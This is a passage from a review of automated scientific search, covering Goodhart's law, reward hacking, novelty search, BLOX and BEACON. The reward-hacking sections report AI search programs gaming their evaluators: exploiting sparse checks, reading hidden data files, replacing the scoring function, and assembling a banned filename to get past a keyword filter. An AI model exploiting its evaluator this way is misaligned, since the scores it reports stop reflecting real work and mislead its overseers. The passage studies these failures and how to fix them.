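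In the other material, bismuth ferrite with a samarium content that rises across the sample to 20 percent, the objective misled the search. As samarium increases, the material stops being ferroelectric, and above about 15 percent most of the hysteresis loops are closed. The objective was to find the lowest voltage that reverses the polarization or, in a separate test, forms a new domain. A closed loop has no meaningful value for either, but the software extracts a number anyway, and noise can make that number very low. The starting measurement with the lowest domain-forming voltage wasn't a proper loop. Standard Bayesian optimization spent many of its 30 steps in this noisy region. With the gate, the search stayed out of it and sampled the region with the lowest genuine voltages, along with some less extreme ones.

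The closed loops were a nuisance only for that purpose. They mark where the material stops being ferroelectric, which a physicist studying the transition would want to map. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion piece on a Springer Nature community site, argues more generally that when automated laboratories filter noise, flag outliers and correct deviations, they can throw away the first sign that the problem is framed wrongly. A larger search doesn't help if the chosen measurements leave out the variable that matters. The piece doesn't estimate how often this happens. Removing the filter can also hurt a search, as in the bismuth ferrite test, where an unfiltered search wasted much of a short run on noise.

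### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Kalinin and colleagues distinguish an experiment's overall aim from its reward. The aim might be a durable solar-cell material, but nobody can tell during a microscope session how much a measurement has contributed to it. The reward is a number that stands in for the aim and is available at once, or at least by the end of the session. People in many fields have found that such a stand-in stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is the popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

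*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of optimizing a score at the expense of the true goal. Universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective. A program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. An evolutionary search for an oscillator circuit produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. In some experiments, the score and performance on the true goal rise together for a while, then performance on the true goal collapses as the score keeps climbing. Early success with a scalarizer is therefore weak evidence that it will keep working.

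Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under two reward functions. One can be the scientist's true goal and the other the proxy. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

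Two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. This is always true in two uninteresting cases. Either one reward is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies identically.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and rewards depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In any such environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. This is true of the set of all policies that may choose at random, and of the set of all policies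 within some fixed margin of the best, so looking only at good policies doesn't avoid the result.

A scalarizer that never reverses the true order of single options can still misrank random choices among them. Suppose a program can measure one of three places, worth 0, 1 and 2 to the scientist, and the scalarizer scores them 0, 0 and 2. It fails to separate the first two places but reverses no pair. If the program picks the third place a quarter of the time and the first place otherwise, its average is 0.5 on both scales. The scalarizer scores this mixture above the second place, 0.5 to 0, but the second place is worth twice as much to the scientist. Average reward weights each option's score by how often it is picked, so a proxy that gives two unequal options the same score will misrank some mixture of the others.

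Useful proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that every reward then has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it, provided at least two policies differ in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that, with each policy's frequencies treated as one point in space, the points do not all lie on one line. The correction is needed because the original claim fails when there are only two policies and one is truly better. A proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is trivial.

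Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. If all three rooms matter equally, a reward that includes only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that includes only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A reward that counts clean rooms and ignores differences in their value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it never reverses the true order. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, even though those two rooms are together worth only 2.5. For these robots, the details a reward omits must not add up to more than any single detail it includes.

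A microscope with a fixed list of places to measure is closer to the finite case, so a harmless simplification may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular scalarizer is one. Some scientific purposes also don't fit the theorem's assumptions. For example, the value of a new spectrum may depend on all the earlier ones, because a second spectrum of a familiar kind adds less information than the first.

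The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair of rewards counts as hackable if they disagree about how to rank just two policies, even if no search would ever find the bad one, so hackability doesn't imply that hacking will occur. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as people's current way of doing the job. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what an experimenter needs to know. In Kalinin's simulations, for instance, the greedy search did worse than random sampling when judged by prediction.

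### Scores that searches have exploited

In molecule design, the score is often a model's prediction. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict whether a molecule acts on a given protein, then used a generator to search for molecules that the classifier rated highly. As controls, they trained a second classifier on the same data with a different random seed, and a third on separate data. The first classifier's ratings climbed well above the controls', so part of the apparent progress came from quirks of one model and its training data. They also showed that inserting a single carbon atom into known molecules was enough to do well on benchmarks meant to reward valid and novel molecules.

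Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, blamed the classifiers rather than the generators. With better-built classifiers, the generated molecules also scored highly on the control models. This makes the problem easier to fix, but the fault is still in the objective, and a chemist without control models would have seen only the rising score.

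Program search has a similar problem, even when ordinary code computes the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve, run on 67 mathematical problems, found loopholes in the evaluator. If a problem requires a function to stay positive everywhere, but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass and may score better than any legitimate one.

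While adapting evaluators from published benchmarks for their own search system, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (*AgentDiscover*, 2026) found several that gave high scores to worthless programs.

| Task | What the program did | Its score | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from a signal | Returned only two data points | 0.926 | 0.727 for the exact clean signal |
| Reorder a table so that a language model can process it faster | Discarded the table and repeated one constant row | 0.994 | 0.737 for the best real reordering |
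| Balance a future workload | Read the hidden file with the future workload | 0.44 (balance only) | 0.25 without the file |
| Balance a future workload | Used answers copied from data that earlier programs had printed | 0.201 | 0.153 for the best honest program |

Some evaluators also ran the candidate program in the same process that calculated the score, so a program could replace the function that measured correlation with one that returned a billion, or print a score of a billion and exit. For the workload task, the team had tried to block access to the file by banning certain keywords, but a program could build the file's name out of pieces.

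Farahbakhsh and colleagues closed most of these gaps with better engineering. They checked that each output was a valid answer, calculated the score in a separate process and kept hidden data out of reach. Engineering could not fix another fault in the signal task, whose score rewarded smoothness so heavily that an oversmoothed signal with the right number of data points could still beat the true one. The team left this score unchanged so that their results would stay comparable with earlier work. Fixing it would take someone who knows which features of the signal a filter should preserve.

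### Twelve weeks of automated research at Amazon

Locking the evaluator is therefore only a partial defense, as *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports from Amazon. AutoResearch is a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits the code that trains another model, runs it, and keeps the change if a chosen score improves. The Amazon team used it to run more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks on two parts of a book recommender. The agent could see the evaluator's output but could not change the evaluator's code.

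The team describes five recurring failures. Runs crashed for technical reasons. The agent forgot earlier results and tried training for 100 epochs at least six times despite instructions not to. It kept making small changes to an exhausted idea. It ignored the resources an experiment would require. It also pursued its score without questioning it, which the team calls metric fixation.

A search can narrow to small changes to an exhausted idea. One system aimed to place each book near others that the same customer might buy, and its score was how often a customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. The score stalled at 5.48 percent while the agent kept recombining the same compressed features. Another language model, set up to step in only when progress stalled, suggested building a richer description of which books customers buy together. With the objective unchanged, the score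 reached 5.98 percent within three more experiments and later peaked at 6.90, compared with 3.79 for a version that engineers had tuned by hand. The team notes that it had no controlled comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the extra experiments alone.

Metric fixation is an example of an objective misleading a search. The other system sorted books into nested groups, and its main score measured how similar the books in each group were, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three levels. The agent found that it could raise the score by allowing more and more groups. Many groups at the deeper levels then held a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of usable group size, but none of the 15 runs met the targets for similarity, genre purity and group size together. The team concluded that the targets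 conflicted, and a person designed a fix outside the model.

Chandran and colleagues say that metric fixation could not occur in the first system because it had only one score. That seems too generous, because a single score can mislead just as well, and a second one mainly makes the problem visible. In this study, the team had not yet tested whether customers bought more books when the next-purchase score rose.

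A fixed score didn't stop the agent from noticing other things, however. During an unrelated experiment, it saw that about 83 percent of the books had no purchase data, so they were missing from the system. Without being asked, it devised a way to add them using their text. The agent's instructions did include statistics about the data, and the team thinks that without them it would have kept improving recommendations for the remaining 17 percent.

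### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians are now arguing about the use of problem-solving as a proxy for understanding. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A week later, 25 Fields medalists issued a declaration, as reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The text, which Tao signed and published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warns that AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks harms the field.

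The argument has the form of Goodhart's law. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. Other mathematicians would then spend years explaining and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI can now produce the solution directly. The signatories fear that companies will rush out results without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work, and that too few mathematicians will be willing to absorb those results. Their complaint applies even when the search meets its objective, since a correct proof still settles the question it addresses.

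Critics of the declaration question whether understanding was ever the agreed purpose. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He places himself among those whom the declaration might seem to criticize, though he agrees that the field faces a crisis. He also gives an example that supports the signatories. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials.

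Others point to the mathematicians' own incentives. M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), observes that universities count papers and citations, and finds it odd to blame machines for becoming good at what the profession rewards. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, doubts that mathematicians have cared for students and ideas as well as the declaration says. Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, notes that mathematicians themselves chose the seven Millennium Prize problems, including Navier-Stokes, as deserving more attention, with a million dollars offered for each. These points suggest that people were optimizing for solved problems before AI was, though they don't show that solved problems are a good proxy.

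In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends the results themselves. Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, and he sees verified machine proofs as adding more theorems of this kind. Someone who needs a theorem as a tool may need to know only that it is true.

Clear targets also have a strong record. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, credit much of the success of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, to a recurring competition called CASP. It posed one well-defined problem and judged every entry by standard measures, so researchers could tell which methods worked. Here the target was close to what people wanted, since biologists can use an accurate structure however the program arrived at it. They argue that science also exists to give people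 understanding, and cite as a warning a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately but had learned forces quite unlike Newton's.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the trade-off. A reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for believing a result, but a search that depends on evaluators can reach only the parts of science that have them. There, clear scores also make the work fast. Georgiev and colleagues, including Tao, usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. The system matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved several. It did best where the score rose smoothly toward a good answer.

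AlphaEvolve's results also suggest that a score can be designed to favor solutions people can understand. AlphaEvolve usually seeks the best object of one given size, and the programs that find it are hard to interpret. In another mode, the score covers many sizes, so a program does well only if its construction works in general. Finding such constructions was harder, but one of them, for a geometric problem, inspired a new paper by Tao. For a related problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third translated the proof into Lean.

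## Searching for outcomes unlike those already seen

SANE spreads its measurements around the sample, but it still ranks them by loop area. Novelty search drops the ranking and looks for results unlike those it already has, whether or not they are better. A scientist who uses it has to say how different any two results are, instead of which results are good.

A novelty search looks for different outcomes rather than different inputs. Spreading experiments evenly over the input space (the recipes or places the experimenter can choose) tends to leave the outcomes bunched together, because many inputs give much the same result. For example, most random mixtures of four oils make droplets that barely move. A novelty search tries to find the few mixtures whose droplets behave differently.

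### The archive and the novelty score

Novelty search began in evolutionary computation, where a program repeatedly selects the best candidates from a population and alters them at random to make new ones. The best candidates are normally those that score highest on an objective. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) replaced the objective with a score for novelty and left the rest of the program unchanged.

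Their reason was that some objectives are deceptive. Candidates that score well lead to a dead end, and the path to the solution goes through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer must first push both fingers inward, which looks like a step backward. They call such intermediate results stepping stones and argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to identify them in advance.

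A novelty search rewards anything new, so it can reward a stepping stone that nobody has recognized as one. It keeps an archive of outcomes that were novel when it found them. The score of a new outcome y is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbors in the archive and the current population:

ρ(y) = [d(y, y₁) + … + d(y, yₖ)] / k,

where y₁ to yₖ are the neighbors and d is a distance that the user chooses. If the score exceeds a threshold, the outcome joins the archive. As a region of outcome space fills up, further results there score less and the search moves on. The archive also stops the program from coming back later and treating old results as new.

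Changing k can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose the outcomes so far are 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, and a model predicts 3.0 for one candidate and 5.1 for another.

| Predicted outcome | Distances to 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Score with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.93 |
| 5.1 | 4.1, 3.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.70 |

With k = 1 the program chooses 3.0, in the middle of the gap. With k = 2 it chooses 5.1, which almost repeats the earlier result of 5.0, because the second-nearest outcome is far away. The scientist may want this, since a second result nearby would help to check whether the first was a fluke. With k = 3 the score is the mean distance to every past outcome, which on a line is always greatest at one end of the range. A search that kept raising k to match the size of the archive would therefore keep choosing the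 ends of the range and leave the gap empty.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. The program NEAT evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. In some runs, NEAT rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. In others, it rewarded them for finishing in new places, measured by the squared distance between final positions. In a third set, it selected robots at random. Each run could try up to 250,000 networks, and a robot solved the maze if it stopped within five units of the goal.

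Both mazes had dead ends that ran toward the goal. In the hard maze, the robot also had to travel well away from the goal before reaching it.

| Maze | Runs solved when rewarding closeness | Runs solved when rewarding novelty | Runs solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

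On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than selecting robots at random, because it gathered the population in the dead ends.

With two outer walls removed, the robot could drive into open space and always find a new place to stop. Novelty search then rarely solved the maze, and its lead over objective-based search was not statistically significant. In the enclosed maze, a robot could reach new places only by learning to get around walls, which it also needed to do to reach the goal.

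The researchers chose final position as the outcome but also tried other descriptions. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path, which made each outcome a list of 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search. Dividing the hard maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares, and treating all robots in the same square as alike, roughly tripled the number of trials needed.

The most informative variant for automated laboratories used distance from the goal as the outcome. The ordinary search had tried to reduce this distance, while the variant looked for values it had not yet seen. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, more than the ordinary search but far fewer than the search over positions. A robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path can be equally far from the goal, and the program then counts them as the same. A scalarizer also gives some different spectra the same value,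 so a search for new scalarizer values can miss a stepping stone to a better result.

Lehman and Stanley got a milder result with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.0 meters, compared with 2.9 for the search that rewarded distance. The best single walker covered 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8. Rewarding distance favors robots that fall a long way forward, while novelty search soon runs out of new ways to fall.

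### The best example of each kind

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps an objective but compares candidates only with others whose outcomes are similar. It divides outcome space into regions and stores the best candidate found in each. The program picks a stored candidate, alters it at random, and checks which region the new outcome falls in. It stores the new candidate if that region is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the one already there, which it replaces. For instance, a search for alloys could return the strongest it found at each density, including densities at which no alloy is very strong.

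The expert must therefore supply an objective and choose the properties that define the regions. When density defines the regions, a weak alloy can survive as a stepping stone only if its density is unusual.

Both methods need many trials. Even the successful maze runs took tens of thousands, while Liu and colleagues' microscope runs stopped at 200 hysteresis loops. A laboratory needs to predict which experiment will give a new outcome before running it.

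### The droplet robot

*A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot, built at the University of Glasgow, that explored a chemical system in this way. The robot mixed four oils, placed four droplets of the mixture in a dish of surfactant solution, and filmed them for 90 seconds. Such droplets can move, divide and merge, and chemists study them as very simple models of cells. The input was the proportion of each oil, and the outcome was the droplets' average speed and the average number of droplets in the dish.

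The robot's program used no archive score. It worked as follows:

1. It picked a random target in outcome space, such as a certain number of droplets moving at a certain speed.
2. It fitted a model to all the results so far.
3. It searched the model for the recipe that should come closest to the target.
4. It ran that recipe, added the result to the data and picked a new target.

Many of the targets were impossible to reach, but they still helped, because when the target speed is too high, the program picks the recipe it predicts will be fastest. Grizou and colleagues compare the method to learning golf by aiming at random spots rather than swinging at random.

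The robot did three runs with random targets and three with random recipes, each with 1,000 experiments. At 27°C, the runs with random targets covered an average of 73 percent of the observable outcome space, compared with 22 percent for random recipes. They produced as much variety in 128 experiments as random recipes did in 1,000. About 395 of their 1,000 experiments also produced droplets faster than 3 millimeters per second, compared with 29 for random recipes, although no one had told the robot to favor speed.

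The discovery in the paper's title came from an anomaly. In an earlier set of three runs, the third produced no droplets faster than 5 millimeters per second, although the first two had. The researchers checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software, and came to suspect the room's temperature, which they had neither controlled nor recorded. To test this, they repeated both methods at two controlled temperatures.

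| Method | Fast droplet experiments at 22.6°C | Fast droplet experiments at 27.0°C |
|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 93 | 395 |
| Random recipes | 19 | 29 |

The difference was statistically significant for random targets (P = 0.005) but not for random recipes (P = 0.22). Further experiments between 20 and 30°C showed six stages of droplet motion, whose timing depended on temperature. The team traced the early, erratic stages to the oil pentanol dissolving rapidly, and the later, smoother motion mainly to the chemical breakdown of the oil diethyl phthalate.

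Grizou and colleagues conclude that only the wider exploration made the anomaly visible. The comparison supports this conclusion for runs of this size, but it includes only three runs per method, and the random recipes also showed a small difference in the same direction. People also did an essential part of the work. Temperature was not among the robot's inputs, and its program could not detect that two runs disagreed. The researchers noticed the disagreement because they expected the runs to match.

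They had also chosen speed and number of droplets as the outcomes, and warn that this choice could limit what the robot discovers. Next, they planned to have software work out the outcome dimensions from the videos.

### Molecules outside the trend

Within months, Terayama, Sumita and colleagues (2020) criticized the droplet work on different grounds in *Pushing property limits in materials discovery via boundless objective-free exploration*. They pointed out that the random targets have to come from a region somebody sets in advance, so the program will not aim for the most unusual materials if they lie outside it.

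Their method, BLOX, needs no boundary. It uses the Stein discrepancy, a measure of how far a set of points is from being evenly spread, which can be calculated without saying where the space ends. If V is the set of outcomes so far and p is the predicted outcome of a new candidate, the candidate's novelty is

SN(p) = SD(V) − SD(V ∪ {p}),

where SD is the Stein discrepancy. This is the amount by which adding p would make the collection more even. A point in the middle of a crowd makes it less even and scores badly, while a point away from the crowd scores well.

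Terayama and colleagues used BLOX to look for molecules that absorb light in unusual ways. Their candidates were 100,000 commercially available molecules from ZINC, a database of possible drugs. The outcomes were the wavelength a molecule absorbs and how strongly it absorbs it. The program began with quantum-mechanical calculations for 10 random molecules. It then trained a model to predict both properties from a molecule's structure, chose the candidate with the highest novelty, ran the same calculations on it, and repeated. Each calculation took about 30 minutes, so checking all 100,000 molecules would have taken more than five years on the same computer.

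After 200 molecules, random sampling had found only wavelengths between 200 and 500 nanometers and fairly weak absorption, mostly below a strength of 0.8. BLOX had already found wavelengths beyond 500 nanometers and strengths above 1. After 2,000 molecules, BLOX had found many that were far from the general trend.

Terayama and colleagues picked eight of these and measured them in the laboratory. For seven, the absorption peaks were close to the calculations in both wavelength and strength. They count all eight as confirmed, but they could not record a spectrum for the eighth, a sedative called paraldehyde, in any available solvent. They suggest that some of the colored molecules might serve as harmless dyes for solar cells, a use nobody had in mind when assembling the database.

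BLOX's performance depended heavily on its predictive model. With a random forest or a support vector model, it spread out quickly. With a neural network, it did no better than random sampling at first because the network predicted poorly from so few examples, but it did well by 2,000 examples. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it can't predict a wavelength longer than the longest one already found. BLOX can still find new outcomes because a molecule's true value may exceed its prediction and the forest can predict new combinations of the two properties.

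Later researchers have used BLOX for other materials. *Efficiently searching extreme mechanical properties via boundless objective-free exploration* (Ojih, Al-Fahdi and colleagues, 2022) combined it with quantum-mechanical calculations to look for materials with extreme mechanical properties. *NIMS-OS* (2023) describes laboratory software with a version of BLOX that proposes several experiments at once, so that a robot can do them together. It picks the most novel candidate, treats the predicted outcome as real, and then picks the next. The developers recommend tracking no more than three or four properties, since the exploration takes longer with each one. *NIMO* (2026), which describes a newer platform that also includes BLOX, recommends the method for building libraries of varied materials and for finding outliers.

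### BEACON

BLOX uses a single prediction for each candidate and ignores how certain the model is. A molecule with a confident prediction of ordinary behavior gets the same score as one about which the model knows almost nothing. Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2026), in *BEACON*, bring that uncertainty into the novelty score. They first posted the method, whose name stands for Bayesian Exploration Algorithm for outCOme Novelty, in 2024. Each round has five steps:

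1. The program fits Gaussian processes to all the results so far, usually one for each property in the outcome.
2. It draws one random function g from the model. This function is a complete guess at how outcomes depend on inputs, and it fits the data about as well as the noise allows.
3. It smooths the archive by replacing each measured outcome with the model's mean prediction for the same input.
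4. It scores each candidate input x by the mean distance from g(x) to the k nearest outcomes in the smoothed archive.
5. It runs the experiment with the highest score and adds the result to the data.

In symbols, the score in step 4 is

a(x) = [d(g(x), m(x₁)) + … + d(g(x), m(xₖ))] / k,

where m is the model's mean prediction and x₁ to xₖ are the past inputs whose smoothed outcomes lie closest to g(x).

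The random draw lets a candidate with an uncertain prediction score well even when its mean prediction is close to a known outcome. Suppose the archive is again 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, with k = 1, and the model predicts 1.1 for two candidates, with an uncertainty of 0.05 for one and 2 for the other. By mean prediction, both score 0.1. If the draw puts each candidate one standard deviation above its mean, the more certain one is drawn at 1.15 and scores 0.05, while the other is drawn at 3.1 and scores 1.9. A different draw might put the uncertain candidate close to a known outcome, and the program would then probably choose another candidate. Over many rounds, though, uncertain candidates get high novelty scores more often. The general technique of choosing by a random draw from a model is called Thompson sampling.

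Without the smoothing in step 3, a repeated experiment could look new just because noise had slightly changed the reading. Tang and colleagues compared the smoothed archive with the raw one at four noise levels on a standard test function. The smoothed archive covered more of the outcome space at every level, and the difference grew with the noise.

They also tested k = 1, 5, 10 and 20 neighbors on three functions, with 50 starting points. The results changed little, except that k = 1 did worse on one function. The reversal in the small example above therefore matters less once the archive has dozens of results. They use k = 10 by default.

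### Distance or coverage

Tang and colleagues measure success by coverage, the share of regions in outcome space that the search has visited, which they call reachability. BEACON doesn't maximize coverage directly. A program could do so by choosing the candidate with the greatest chance of landing in an unvisited region:

P(new region) = the sum, over all unvisited regions C, of P(f(x) lies in C),

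where f(x) is the true outcome for input x.

This formula requires someone to define the regions before the search. If the regions are the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on, and the program has already seen an outcome of 1.0, then 0.99 counts as new but 1.9 doesn't. The number of regions also grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten intervals for each of six properties make a million regions, and the program would have to consider the unvisited ones for every candidate. BEACON needs only a distance between outcomes, and regions are used only afterward, to measure how well it did. In a small one-dimensional example, the two scoring methods ranked candidates similarly, with a correlation of 0.77.

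### How BEACON performed

Most tests began with 20 random points, continued for 80 to 300 more, and were repeated 20 times. Three tests used stored data on metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can hold gases.

| Test | What the program could choose | What it was exploring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function with two outputs | Six numbers | 100 regions, most of them rarely reached | Nearly 80% coverage, with every other method under about 40% |
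| Hydrogen storage | 98,000 frameworks | 25 ranges of hydrogen uptake | Full coverage |
| Nitrogen removal | 5,224 frameworks | 25 ranges of nitrogen uptake | Full coverage |
| Carbon dioxide and methane | 7,000 frameworks | A 10 by 10 grid of uptakes | Full coverage |
| Maze | Eight settings of a controller | Final position of a ball | The only method to solve the maze in every repeat |

BEACON also had the highest coverage on three sets of molecules and on nine versions of standard test functions. Its lead generally grew with the number of inputs. On two of the functions, Tang and colleagues recalculated coverage with 10, 50 and 100 regions, and BEACON still had the highest coverage each time.

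A method that looks for new outcomes ought to do well when the measure is the variety of outcomes. On the framework data, BEACON's rivals sampled at random, spread out over the inputs or measured where the model was uncertain. None aimed at new outcomes, since the evolutionary versions of novelty search can't choose from a fixed list and so couldn't be included. The tests are therefore good evidence for aiming at outcomes, but weaker evidence that BEACON is the best way to do it, because Tang and colleagues didn't compare it with BLOX or with random targets, both of which can choose from a list.

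The maze is a stronger test because success meant reaching the goal, and BEACON did not use that measure in its search. The researchers compared it with methods that included evolutionary novelty search and expected improvement, which aimed to bring the ball closer to the goal and sometimes got stuck. But they had described outcomes by final position, as in Lehman and Stanley's maze, so a search that visited every position was bound to reach the goal.

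The method can miss abrupt changes in outcomes because its Gaussian processes can smooth over a narrow region where a material changes phase. If the early data contain no hint of such a region, the random draws will rarely include one. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that only broad sampling or luck will then find it. They recommend spreading the starting points widely and adding some exploration of the inputs when coverage stops rising. This weakness matters for discovery because a sudden change of behavior is often what a scientist would most like to find.

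Pratiush and colleagues have since paired BEACON with deep kernel learning to guide microscopes.

### Are new outcomes worth finding?

The main objection to novelty search is that most new outcomes are useless, and a laboratory can produce an endless variety of them. A contaminated sample, a damaged microscope tip or a drifting detector can each give a spectrum unlike any before it, which the program will score highly. Smoothing removes random noise but not a fault that produces a consistent result. The maze without outer walls had the same problem, since nearly all the new places to stop were in the open space outside it.

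Lehman and Stanley reply that most real tasks limit behavior in some way, as walls do in a maze. A two-legged robot can fall in only so many ways, and once the search has found them, a robot has to stay up to do something new. They add that NEAT starts with simple networks, so the search tends to find simple behavior before chaotic behavior. But they accept that a program could keep finding new places to stop in a maze forever, and that people would soon lose interest. They also doubt that the method suits tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing physical restricts what a candidate can do.

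They suggest a minimum criterion for such cases. The program would reward novelty only in candidates that pass a basic test, much as organisms can live in very different ways so long as they reproduce. In a laboratory, the test might be that a hysteresis loop is open or that a crystal is stable. The gate in SANE applies this kind of test in a search with an ordinary objective, although its strict version also excluded a region of good loops. A test that is too strict can remove the stepping stones that novelty search is meant to preserve.

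Another reply is to let users say which outcomes interest them. In user-guided BEACON, a variant from Tang and colleagues, the user divides outcome space into regions and rules out some of them because the search has already been there or because nobody wants such outcomes. The program then considers only candidates whose outcome in the current random draw falls outside the excluded regions.

One test of BEACON used a network that draws handwritten digits. The program chose among 2,000 settings of the network and had to produce all ten digits. Ordinary BEACON compared the images pixel by pixel, so two ways of drawing a 4 could count as very different. In the user-guided version, an image classifier stood in for the user and identified which digits the program had already found. That version found all ten sooner because it had better information about which differences matter than the pixels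 alone provided.

The other test was a search for materials to soak up spilled oil. The user divided the outcome space finely where both capacity and strength were high, and coarsely elsewhere. The program covered these preferred regions faster than ordinary BEACON. The user had to know beforehand that capacity and strength were desirable, as with a scalarizer, but did not have to say how much of one to trade for the other.

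People can also wait until after the search to judge the outcomes. Lehman and Stanley propose finding rough solutions with novelty search, then improving the most promising ones with an ordinary objective. They cite a 2009 experiment by Mouret on their maze, in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with the objective found more exact ones. Terayama and colleagues similarly picked eight molecules out of 2,000 for the laboratory. The drawback is that many experiments produce outcomes nobody will select, which is easier to accept for a 30-minute calculation than for a material that takes months to make.

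Some recent methods reward both novelty and quality instead of choosing between them. *Novelty-aware evolutionary Bayesian optimisation for multi-objective discovery science* (Aqeeli, Leelawat and Shorthouse, 2026) keeps several objectives and uses novelty only to select each batch of experiments. Without novelty weighting, the program would fill a batch with near-copies of one good candidate. The weighting reduced this repetition and improved the results when there were few experiments.

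*Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a search for new crystals, shows that the archive has to grow for this to work. The program's reward combined predicted stability with distance from the crystals in a standard collection. When that collection was fixed, the program could propose one high-scoring composition repeatedly, because its own discoveries were never added to it. With the fixed collection and one other safeguard, 2.0 percent of the program's proposals were nearly stable, distinct from one another and new. When the program instead compared each proposal with its own earlier ones as well as the collection, with no other safeguard, the figure rose to 37.1 percent.

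## Novelty-seeking experiments on automated microscopes

Researchers at Oak Ridge and the University of Tennessee have adapted novelty search for microscopes, mainly because the usual acquisition functions often settle on one small part of a sample. The definition of novelty varies among their programs, and an expert has to decide whether it means an unfamiliar scalarizer value, curve shape, or structure in the image.

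### Searches that settle in one place

Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Initial Choices and In-Loop Interventions on Learning Dynamics*, called the problem "exploratory stagnation". In some of their experiments with a scanning probe microscope, the search concentrated on the same few points regardless of the starting measurements or acquisition function. The model's learning curve still fell smoothly in these experiments, so an operator who watched only that curve might have thought the search was going well.

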